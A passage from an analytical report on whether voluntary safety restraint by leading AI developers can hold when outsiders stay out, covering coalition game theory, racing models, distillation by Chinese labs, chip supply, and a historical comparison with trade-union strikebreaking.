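Throughout the example, exclusion ends the members' restraint only when it leaves the coalition too small for its members to benefit from caution. When enough members remain, the coalition may lose a willing participant, but exclusion doesn't lead anyone to defect.

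### Open and exclusive membership

Coalitions also differ in whether they admit anyone who accepts the terms. Sang-Seung Yi, in *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997), showed that the effect of open membership depends on how a coalition's growth affects outsiders. If growth harms outsiders, open membership can bring everyone in, while members who can refuse applicants typically stop admitting them before everyone has joined. If growth benefits outsiders, some typically stay out to free-ride, even when anyone may join.

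Safety restraint belongs mainly to the second case, because outsiders benefit from it without restraining themselves. In *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* (2009), Finus and Rundshagen compared six sets of rules for such situations and showed that agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive than open membership, and easier still when forming a coalition requires more consensus. Their earlier paper, *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (2003), compared six such rules while allowing countries to differ in any way.

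Letting members refuse applicants makes an agreement more stable because fewer moves can disturb it. An agreement with open membership has to survive every departure and every arrival, including arrivals that upset the bargain among existing members. This result alone doesn't justify keeping developers out, since a stable agreement could still be small and achieve very little. In the six-developer example without a club benefit, the power to refuse applicants makes no difference, because no outsider wants to join the three-member coalition.

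Suppose all six developers in the example sign an agreement that requires consensus, so it lapses if anyone leaves. A developer that left would get 0 instead of the 5 it could get if the others continued, so it stays and receives 3.5. But the threat to let the agreement lapse may not be credible, because once one developer had left, the other five would get 2.5 each by continuing and nothing by letting it lapse.

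Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety is similarly all-or-nothing, since it depends on every frontier rival. A coalition can require unanimity among its own members and still leave other developers out. But if the condition covers the whole industry, the coalition can meet it only by persuading or compelling the developers it has barred.

### Unequal developers and uncertain harm

AI developers differ widely. FAO notes that differences between countries make it easier to see how a treaty could form, because those with the most to gain join first, but also allow several stable outcomes. In the example, a developer that valued its own caution at more than 2.5, perhaps because it feared being sued, would be cautious without any coalition.

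Small developers and open-weight developers differ from the standard case in opposite ways. Suppose a startup gives up 0.25 by being cautious, and everyone, including the startup, gains only 0.1 because its models are weak. Three frontier developers would lose very little by leaving it out, and a club benefit just above 0.15 would be enough to attract it.

Suppose an open-weight developer at the frontier can exercise caution that is worth 1 to each of the six developers, itself included, but costs it 5 because its business depends on free downloads. It would join willingly only for a club benefit above 4. A coalition of this developer and three others would gain only 4 in total from its caution, less than the cost of 5. All six developers would gain 6, so the others could in principle pay it to agree. Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012) worked out ways of dividing the gains that stabilise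 the best of the potentially stable coalitions. Without such payments, excluding this developer has no effect on its behaviour, though its expansion may still make the others' restraint less useful.

Developers also disagree about how much harm caution prevents. If all six think there is only a 50 per cent chance that the danger is real, one developer's caution has an expected value of 0.5 to each of them, and caution is worthwhile only if all six take part. At 40 per cent, no coalition will act. Disagreement can cause trouble sooner than shared doubt. In the original coalition of three, a member that lowered its estimate from certainty to 80 per cent would expect a benefit of 2.4, less than the 2.5 it gives up, and would leave. The other two would then stop as well, unless an outsider took its place. A coalition with no members to spare can therefore fail because one company changes its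 mind, even if outsiders do nothing new.

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, examined perceived risk more formally by simulating 100 AI researchers, divided into groups of up to 20, who either follow an ethical norm or ignore it. Following it uses up a fraction c of a researcher's resources. If too few in a group comply, there is a probability r that everyone in that group loses a fraction m of their resources. A researcher whose choice decides the outcome does better by complying if rm is greater than c. Over time, researchers tend to copy those who do better. Cooperation was more likely in small groups, when complying used few resources and the perceived risk of failure was high.

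The result about small groups doesn't show that a small safety coalition will work. In the model, a group suffers only from the failures of its own members. But if three of ten AI companies cooperate perfectly, they are still exposed to failures at the other seven. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that everyone who agrees to cooperate does, which rules out cheating.

### Racing for a prize

In the six-developer example, caution costs 2.5 regardless of what outsiders do. But if developers compete for customers, caution costs more when a rival is not cautious. If each outsider took business worth 0.2 from every member, the members of a three-developer coalition would each have a net loss of 0.1 from being cautious, so the coalition would need a fourth member. Losing business to outsiders therefore raises the number of members a coalition needs, as leakage does.

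In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled a much stronger form of this competition. Three identical companies choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that advances faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. Each company therefore gets the full benefit of moving faster but bears only a third of the industry's loss from the added danger.

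In Gan's main scenario, the three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all three followed the same rule on research spending, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. The 75 per cent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as an illustration rather than an estimate. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

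The model supports the worry that an outsider with a serious chance of winning the prize can undermine everyone else's restraint. It applies less to a small developer with no chance of winning, because all the companies in it are equal. Gan mainly compares three companies that race with the same three under a common rule. He assumes the rule without explaining why each company would accept it, so the comparison doesn't show whether two companies would hold back if the third stayed out.

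Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord. Audits can reduce danger if companies respond by working harder on safety. But the Accord lets each company choose its own speed, so each still gains as much by going faster as it did before. Even if a rule made every company spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 53.6 per cent in the main scenario.

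Gan's more surprising result, for open source, is that if every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. That is very different from a single outsider publishing its weights while the members keep their research private. Gan adds that real releases come late, omit some research and help foreign rivals.

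### Repeated play

Developers keep dealing with each other after a breach, so they can make future cooperation depend on past conduct. Suppose all six developers in the example agree to be cautious every year and to abandon caution permanently if anyone breaks the agreement. A developer that cheats gets 5 instead of 3.5 in the first year, a gain of 1.5, but then loses 3.5 in every later year. It will comply unless it cares very little about the future.

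But the other five may not carry out the punishment, because each would get 2.5 a year by forgiving the cheat and continuing without it, and nothing by abandoning caution. A developer that expects forgiveness will cheat. Barrett addressed this problem in a second model, where countries interact indefinitely and a punishment has to be one they wouldn't agree to drop. He again found that treaties do little when many countries share the resource.

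Repeated play can also help a coalition hold if developers think several moves ahead. Suppose the six developers expect one departure to prompt others until only three members remain. The first to leave would end up with an outsider's payoff of 3, less than the 3.5 it had as a member, so full membership could hold. This works only if every developer starts as a member. If the agreement begins with five, each member gets 2.5 and would end up with 3 by leaving.

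A threat to resume racing is easier to believe when there are only two companies, because if one defects, the other has no remaining partners to cooperate with. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each race, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, on a scale where the maximum development speed is 1. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

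The companies' behaviour depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single rate. If this rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the two companies cannot sustain a safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between the limits, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do, so an agreement that changes expectations could be enough to stop the race.

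The model has only two companies, so it includes no outsider, but its treatment of a lagging company suggests how one might affect a coalition. When the two companies are pacing, one that has fallen behind may race until it catches up, and this does not make the frontier more dangerous. A less capable outsider could also race to catch up without defeating the coalition members' purpose, though it might take some of their profits. Once it passed them, it would determine the risk for everyone, and further restraint by the members could not lower that risk.

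A coalition can also punish members that cheat by cutting off their access to its benefits. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, imagined a regulator that arranges deals between AI companies to share computing power and data. It charges a fee on each deal and spends the money on safety research. Companies that have met through the regulator could avoid the fee by dealing directly, but if caught they would lose access to all future deals. When there are few companies and they expect many more deals, that loss outweighs the saving. The model assumes that the fees pay for research that does not speed up the race. The penalty only works on companies that have access to lose, so a coalition cannot use it against a developer it never admitted.

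### Hidden breaches

These punishments are useless if nobody notices the breach. *To regulate or not* (2019), a study of AI races, gives teams that neglect safety some probability of being found out. Its model divides the market in each round according to how fast teams develop, and a team that is caught earns nothing. To illustrate, suppose six teams share a market worth 12, safety costs each of them 0.5, and a team that ignores safety works twice as fast. If all are safe, each earns 1.5. A single unsafe team would earn about 3.4 if it escaped detection, so ignoring safety is more profitable in that round unless the chance of being caught is above 56 per cent.

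In this model, every unsafe team has the same chance of being detected. In a safety coalition, members may accept inspections that outsiders avoid, so a developer planning to cut corners has another reason to stay out. Barring a developer that would have accepted inspection also leaves that developer uninspected.

Fudenberg and Koh study one such blind spot, the delay between a model's development and its release, when the rival cannot see it. A company that secretly races during the delay gains a lasting lead. If safety advances at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives that company a lead equal to three months of development at full speed. In most of the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants every frontier company to accept, could shorten the delay for members. An outsider without evaluators could still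 surprise them, and members who feared this might start racing before they had any evidence that the outsider was doing so.

Monitoring also has a cost that may discourage countries from joining. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. With his illustrative payoffs, each country values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1 and an undetected advance at 3.2. The more inspectors can expect to find each month, the more the monitoring costs. To deter a secret advance by the follower, they must be able to make m findings a month on average, where

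m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)]/w ≈ 0.383/w,

and w is the number of months the leader has to respond. Neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, because beyond that point monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so m has to be only about 0.032. That gives a 32 per cent chance of detecting the breach in time, which is enough to make cheating unattractive even though about two in three attempts would succeed. As the countries acquire more computing power during the pause, the follower could catch up faster, so inspectors would have to work harder. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the countries will pay. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it would prevent any agreement.

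This agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Such a follower could close the six-month gap in 4.4 months and would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would accept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise links the stability of an AI treaty to how much the first country to break it would improve its chances of winning the race.

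Gan considers two countries with no rival outside their agreement. If a third country or an uninspected developer could catch up during the pause, the two countries would also have to monitor that rival, without the right to inspect it.

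## When leading developers hold back, do outsiders fill the gap or fall behind too?

The six-developer example assumed that outsiders undo 40 per cent of the members' restraint, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. It depends on how easily outsiders can take the members' customers and how much their progress relies on the members' new models.

### Outsiders as competitors

Leakage in an ordinary market follows from supply and demand. Suppose the members of a coalition withdraw a quantity R from sale and the price rises by p. Outsiders then supply an extra sp, where s is the strength of their response to price, and customers buy dp less. The price stops rising when these two responses add up to the quantity withdrawn:

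R = sp + dp, so p = R/(s + d).

The outsiders' extra sales are sp, which equals sR/(s + d). As a share of the members' restraint, this is

leakage = s/(s + d).

When d is 1, outsiders who can barely expand (s = 0.25) undo 20 per cent of the restraint, while those who can expand easily (s = 3) undo 75 per cent.

In AI, s depends partly on how a developer distributes its model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can take on only as many new customers as its chips can serve. An open-weight developer's users supply the chips, so it has no such limit and its s is likely to be higher. The value of d depends on whether customers would rather wait for the members' next model than settle for a weaker one today.

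Many customers may switch to an outsider's model whether or not the leaders hold anything back, because it already does what they want. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reported that the open-weight V4 cost at least four times less than its American competitors, although DeepSeek conceded that the model trailed the best of them. Leakage concerns only the customers who would have bought a new frontier model and turn to an outsider because they cannot get one. A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk concluded that American companies would lose revenue if they slowed down, but that this money would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

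Large rivals also react to one another directly. In 1985 the economists Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer distinguished two kinds of reaction. Two firms' actions are strategic substitutes if a more aggressive move by one makes aggression less profitable for the other, and strategic complements if it makes aggression more profitable. One firm's restraint therefore encourages the other to expand if their actions are substitutes, and to hold back too if they are complements.

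Sales are usually substitutes in this sense, but haste may be a complement, since a company often cuts corners because its rival is pulling ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired anonymous participants who played rival companies for at least five rounds. They could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most progress at the end achieved supremacy. The experiment found that falling behind drove participants to develop unsafely. If real companies behave the same way, leaders who slow down will relieve some of the pressure on those behind them to be reckless. An outsider could then gain customers from the members' restraint and still become more careful.

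### Outsiders as followers

Pass-through depends on what outsiders are able to do, whatever they would like to do. Let φ be the share of their progress that comes from following the leaders. Then

outsiders' progress = (1 − φ) × their own pace + φ × the leaders' pace.

As an illustration, measure progress in months of work at the frontier's normal speed. Suppose that outsiders would be 13 months behind if they could not copy, and that copying halves the gap to 6.5 months, so φ is 0.5. The leaders now work at half speed for a year and advance by six months. Outsiders continue their own research at full speed but have less to learn from, so they advance by

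0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 9 months

instead of 12. The gap shrinks from 6.5 to 3.5 months. The slowdown has therefore cost the outsiders a quarter of their progress and the leaders almost half of their lead.

The result is sensitive to φ. In every case in the next table, the gap starts at 6.5 months and the leaders again work at half speed for a year. The last column gives the total progress that leaders could forgo before outsiders caught up, which is 6.5/(1 − φ).

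| φ | Outsiders' progress in the year (months) | Gap after the year (months) | Progress leaders could forgo (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 2 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 3.5 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 5 | 26 |

Amodei's case for pacing implicitly uses the top row. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead before Chinese projects pull ahead. This is correct if outsiders keep their full speed, but if half of their progress depends on the leaders, the same lead allows twice the slowdown. A better estimate of φ may still not settle the matter politically. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with pacing, and nobody had a clear answer.

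The illustration leaves out delays. Outsiders who are 6.5 months behind can still learn from existing models and research, so the slowdown might not affect them at first. If the effect took six months to reach them, they would advance by 10.5 months over the year and the gap would shrink to two months. A short pause by the leaders might therefore end before it slowed outsiders much.

Copying also becomes less useful as the gap closes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways a developer with little computing power can keep up with richer rivals: innovate faster than they do, reproduce their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only faster innovation gives it a chance of overtaking them, although catching up by the other two methods could make it easier to pull ahead later.

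### How far behind the outsiders are

Almost all the measurements compare Chinese developers with American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests of ability into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to match American models' scores. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The scores behind an average can have considerable measurement error. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the index in November 2025, with a margin of error from about 143 to 147. That range just includes the score of OpenAI's o3, released almost seven months earlier, so it is hard to say exactly when the American frontier passed Kimi's level. The index also covers non-Chinese outsiders such as Mistral, whose Medium 3, from May 2025, scored about the same as a model Anthropic had released more than six months earlier.

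More recent estimates suggest that the gap narrowed and then perhaps widened. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed frontier models in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that a gap of three to six months might grow to nine as Chinese companies lost access to chips and American models.

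Rankings can give a different impression because they show the order of models at one moment. War on the Rocks cited a Stanford report showing that the American lead on the Arena leaderboard had fallen from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. But Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for intelligence shortly after its release in July and had dropped to ninth by mid-September, after the leaders released newer models. If the leaders had held their models back, Kimi K3 would have kept its place for longer, which is the competitive disadvantage that members fear.

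The estimates in months all measure how long ago the leaders were at the outsiders' present level, but a coalition needs to know how long outsiders will take to reach its members' present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes these two gaps and notes that the second is harder to estimate. The two are equal if outsiders keep advancing at the frontier's normal speed. In the illustration, however, the slowdown reduces outsiders to three-quarters of that speed, so they would need 8.7 months instead of 6.5 to match the leaders' current model.

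### How much of their progress comes from the leaders

The best-known estimate of distillation's effect comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, the institute found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how much computing power has improved models in the past, it estimated that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments to estimate that copying recovers about 6.5 of those months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

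Both figures imply a φ close to 0.5, but the starting point is uncertain. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage would mean a lead of roughly 14 to 29 months. The measured gap is seven months, so Chinese developers would be making up between half and three-quarters of their disadvantage by some means.

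Distillation is only one of those means. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, and suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. A follower can read about techniques that have already worked, hear of others informally, wait for training data to become cheaper, or steal secrets. A slowdown by the leaders would eventually reduce every form of drafting, whereas a ban on distillation would affect only one.

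Chinese developers may also use their chips better. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits them with leading research on making models more efficient, including a method from DeepSeek. Any share of the missing months that comes from such work is the outsiders' own progress, so a slowdown by leading developers would not affect it. ChinaTalk doubts that this share is large, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and Chinese discoveries spread to American developers too.

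*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without access to American models. Beren accepts that these models' outputs give a new model a very good start in learning to reason, but thinks they are far from the main source of progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that distillation in the strict technical sense is impossible through a company's public service, which doesn't reveal the necessary information. Outsiders can instead train on the text that a stronger model produces. If these views are right, φ may be well below 0.5, and a coalition that relied on 0.5 would lose its lead sooner than expected.

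### What the distillation campaigns show

The companies' own counts show that copying happens on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of them, according to ChinaTalk. Hindustan Times put the total in Anthropic's next report, in September, at more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* attributed over 151 million messages to Alibaba.

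These numbers measure how much text the companies collected, which is a poor guide to how much their models learned from it. They also come from Anthropic, which has asked Congress to outlaw the practice. In *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, Thorbecke (2026) reports Qian's warning that it is probably an exaggeration to treat every unofficial Chinese account as part of a distillation campaign, since students and professors use them too. The Chinese government denies the American accusations. A memo from Fudan University (2026) argues that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests.

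A controlled experiment gives better evidence of what copied text can do. Hindustan Times reported that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Anthropic's smaller count of 16 million exchanges is 20 times as many. But DeepSeek was copying its own model, and improving a small model this way is much easier than bringing a large one up to the frontier.

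The technique is so useful because leading developers have to learn new skills through trial and error, while a follower can train on the successful results without repeating all the failures. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from those that succeed. In early 2024 the share was about a twentieth.

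Copying is also common outside China. CNAS (2026) noted that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its models, used distillation in developing Olmo 3, and that OpenAI offers customers tools for authorised distillation. A slowdown at the frontier could therefore also affect small American and European developers, although nobody seems to have estimated φ for them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that Washington should punish large-scale fraud without restricting distillation itself, partly because a ban would protect two or three frontier companies and harm everyone else.

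### What happens if the leaders stop the copying

Anthropic and OpenAI have both strengthened their defences. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its testers' success in recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. These figures measure different things, and each company is reporting on its own defences. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and ChinaTalk considers coding skill, where Chinese companies are closest to the frontier, especially hard to protect. The measures may also cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

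The progress formula above cannot predict the effect of such defences. At normal speed both of its terms equal 12 months a year, so it implies that outsiders who stopped copying would lose nothing. ByteDance's experience suggests otherwise. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and he acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. It is more realistic to apply φ to the size of the gap:

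gap = (1 − φ) × the gap without copying.

This gives the same 3.5 months in the original illustration because, without copying, a year at half speed would reduce the gap from 13 months to seven. But if defences had lowered φ to 0.25, the gap with copying would move towards 5.25 months.

Defences therefore help the leaders keep their advantage during a slowdown, but also leave outsiders less dependent on the leaders' pace. Zhang apparently wanted that independence. The Chinese news site LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let a company surpass the frontier. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting off their rivals if those rivals then learn to advance without them. ByteDance can afford to try because it has other income, which most startups lack.

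### Slower development or later release

A coalition can slow model development, or it can develop models at full speed and delay their release. ChinaTalk finds that these two approaches affect outsiders differently.

ChinaTalk expects that if development slowed, for instance through limits on computing power, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each further improvement requires a multiple of the computing power used for the last. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. American developers who gave up half of their computing power would still have eight times as much as their Chinese rivals. The gap without copying would eventually fall to 9.75 months, and if copying still halved it, the actual gap would be about 4.9 months instead of 6.5. This assumes that the past relation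 between computing power and ability continues.

When leaders delay releases but continue their research, outsiders have older models to copy. If members waited six months longer before each release and φ were 0.5, outsiders would eventually fall three months further behind, widening the true gap from 6.5 to 9.5 months. But customers can use only the models that members have released, so the outsiders' disadvantage in the market would shrink from 6.5 to 3.5 months. Members could therefore extend their technical lead and still lose business.

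ChinaTalk is more optimistic about the second comparison. It argues that if copying is worth about six months and the leaders delay releases by six months, outsiders lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the best available models may hardly change. That would require outsiders to depend almost entirely on released models, but they also do their own research and learn some of the leaders' ideas before release.

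Delaying release helps with dangers that begin when the public gets access, such as the network attacks in the seven-company hypothetical, but not with dangers inside the companies that build the models. ChinaTalk declines to call it pacing because capabilities keep growing at the same speed inside those companies. If members worry about losing control of a system during training, they have to slow development, which puts their lead at greater risk.

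### Chips as a limit on outsiders

In a statement on American leadership in AI, Anthropic says computing power is what limits Chinese developers' ability to keep up. It believes they have stayed close by exploiting gaps in export controls and by large-scale distillation. Estimates of China's shortage vary with what they count. Just Security cited a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, or about five to one. The Institute for Progress compared leading developers and estimated the ratio at 16 to one.

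Chinese factories cannot quickly close the gap. 80,000 Hours reported that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they rent most of them in data centres abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's newer technology for linking chips had less than half the data capacity of Nvidia's.

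Governments outside China can constrain outsiders that depend on rented chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu allegedly postponed releases in late 2026 after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip rentals, which also left data centres in the region with unused capacity. A coalition that includes the governments that control the chip supply can therefore limit leakage even when an outsider wants to expand, which a coalition of companies alone cannot do.

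A chip shortage limits how many customers an outsider can serve more than it limits the outsider's ability to build one good model. In 2025, Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compared chips to production lines, because a company with few lines can still make a flagship product, but not in large numbers. In the leakage formula, the shortage lowers s for an outsider that runs its own service. It lowers s much less for an open-weight developer, because an American company can download the model and run it on American chips.

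Small developers in countries with unrestricted access to chips face a different situation. If coalition members agree to train less, they will need fewer chips, and suppliers will look for other buyers. Amazon says it cannot meet its customers' demand for computing power, so other buyers would probably take the chips, and these could include outsiders who previously couldn't get enough. Restraint in training might then speed up a startup in California while depriving a company in Beijing of models to copy.

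### Whether a follower would choose to stop

Pass-through slows outsiders without their consent, but a coalition would be more secure if they also wanted to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, examines when they might. It models two states that can each pause or race towards artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns to prohibit superintelligence.

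A state that wins safely receives 1. If its rival wins safely, it receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C, which may exceed the value of winning. A racing state that wins causes a catastrophe with probability r, set at 15 per cent, while a pausing one causes none. When both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

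where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chances. The laggard is therefore willing to pause alongside the leader only if

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))P − 1.

In this example, W = 1, so the winner gets everything, and σ = 0.1. If the two states are level, each will pause alongside the other when it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If one state leads by 0.2, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning, and the laggard will pause alongside it only if this ratio, C, is at least 3.6. Once C reaches about 1.4, the leader will pause even if the laggard races. When C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader therefore pauses and the laggard races.

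Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". The leader is far enough ahead to be cautious, while the laggard sees its only chance to win. In the example, racing raises the laggard's probability of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. In the other possible outcomes, both pause, both race, or both would like to pause but each needs to trust the other first.

An opinion article in The New Indian Express uses this model to criticise Amodei's plan. It argues that he assumes the laggard will not stop and tries to hold it back with export controls, although in the model Subversion ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more. The formula strengthens this point, because a larger lead makes the laggard less willing to pause. At a lead of 0.4, its threshold is 4.1.

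But the larger lead also makes a racing laggard less dangerous. Its chance of beating a paused leader falls from 38 to 8 per cent, and the risk that it causes a catastrophe falls from about 6 to 1 per cent. Export controls could therefore protect the leader's pause even if they don't persuade the laggard. Only evidence about the danger or a smaller winner's advantage would do that. If the laggard thought W was 0.7, its threshold at a lead of 0.2 would drop from 3.6 to 2.2.

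Beijing does not seem close to pausing. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* reported in October 2026 that Chinese state media had dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, one of its speakers, believes China takes the risks seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If so, they may have less to gain from winning than the example assumes, and may feel less urgency to race while the Americans wait.

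Leaders can also talk themselves out of pausing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a company that believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Its gain from being first is

π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂),

where V is the prize, I the investment, D the damage from a catastrophe, and π₁ and π₂ the probabilities it assigns to its own system and its rival's being safe. With V = 10, I = 2, D = 20 and both probabilities at 0.9, the gain is 7. If the company thinks that its rival's system has only a 0.7 chance of being safe, the gain rises to 11. A coalition whose members regard themselves as the responsible developers may therefore find it harder to stay paused while a careless outsider advances.

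None of these race models includes laggards copying leaders. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard gets the same boost from racing no matter how little new work the leader produces. If the laggard learns from the leader, a pause by the leader would reduce that boost and make racing less attractive. Their model also has only two players, and they expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause.

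### Why one release may be enough

An outsider's release of a dangerous model differs from most of the behaviour in these market models because one outsider can be enough to fill the gap. A strikebreaker can fill only one post, so an employer needs many of them to defeat a strike. A single model can serve any number of users who have the chips to run it, and if its developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw it. If each of ten strikers has a 10 per cent chance of returning to work, one post in ten will be filled on average. If each of ten outsiders independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing the model that a coalition is withholding, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

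The leakage formula then has to be applied to each capability separately. Until an outsider can match the withheld model, s is close to zero for customers who need that model's ability, and the members' restraint works. Once a matching model is released with open weights, s is so large that leakage approaches 100 per cent, and every other outsider can learn from the released model. The members can still hold back more advanced capabilities, but continuing to withhold this one achieves little.

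The coalition's restraint therefore provides only a limited period, whose length depends on the fastest capable outsider. Weak outsiders matter much less, even in large numbers, so averages across all Chinese developers, or all open-weight ones, could overstate the time available. In the hypothetical seven-company case, defenders needed six months to repair their networks. With an outsider 6.5 months behind, they would barely have enough time at normal speed, and the extra two months from a half-speed slowdown could be valuable.

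ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes an example of such a period. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos raised serious security concerns because it could break into computer systems. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year, while the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. A company that can build such a model need not publish it. Thorbecke cited a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, and Schaefer thought that a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight releases.

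## What happened when trade unions shut workers out?

AI coalitions are too new to show how developers behave after years of exclusion or how they change once admitted. Trade unions have a much longer record. Between the 1870s and the 1930s, many American unions refused to admit Black workers, employers hired Black workers to replace strikers, and some unions later changed their rules. The comparison is imperfect because a replacement worker fills only one post, while an AI model can be copied. The excluded workers also had more to weigh than the wage on offer, since they lived in a country that denied many of them basic civil rights.

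### Why a strike depends on people outside it

Strikers stop work so that their employer loses money until it meets their demands. The employer can hire strikebreakers, who take the strikers' jobs. This saves money if the replacements cost less than the lost production and concessions would.

Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022), in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, studied 4,528 American strikes from 1881 to 1886. Workers won at least some of their demands in about 53 per cent of them. Employers brought in replacements in about 40 per cent, which lowered the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Union backing raised it by only about 14 points. Replacements from nearby and from far away had about the same effect, so strikers needed the cooperation of people well beyond their own town.

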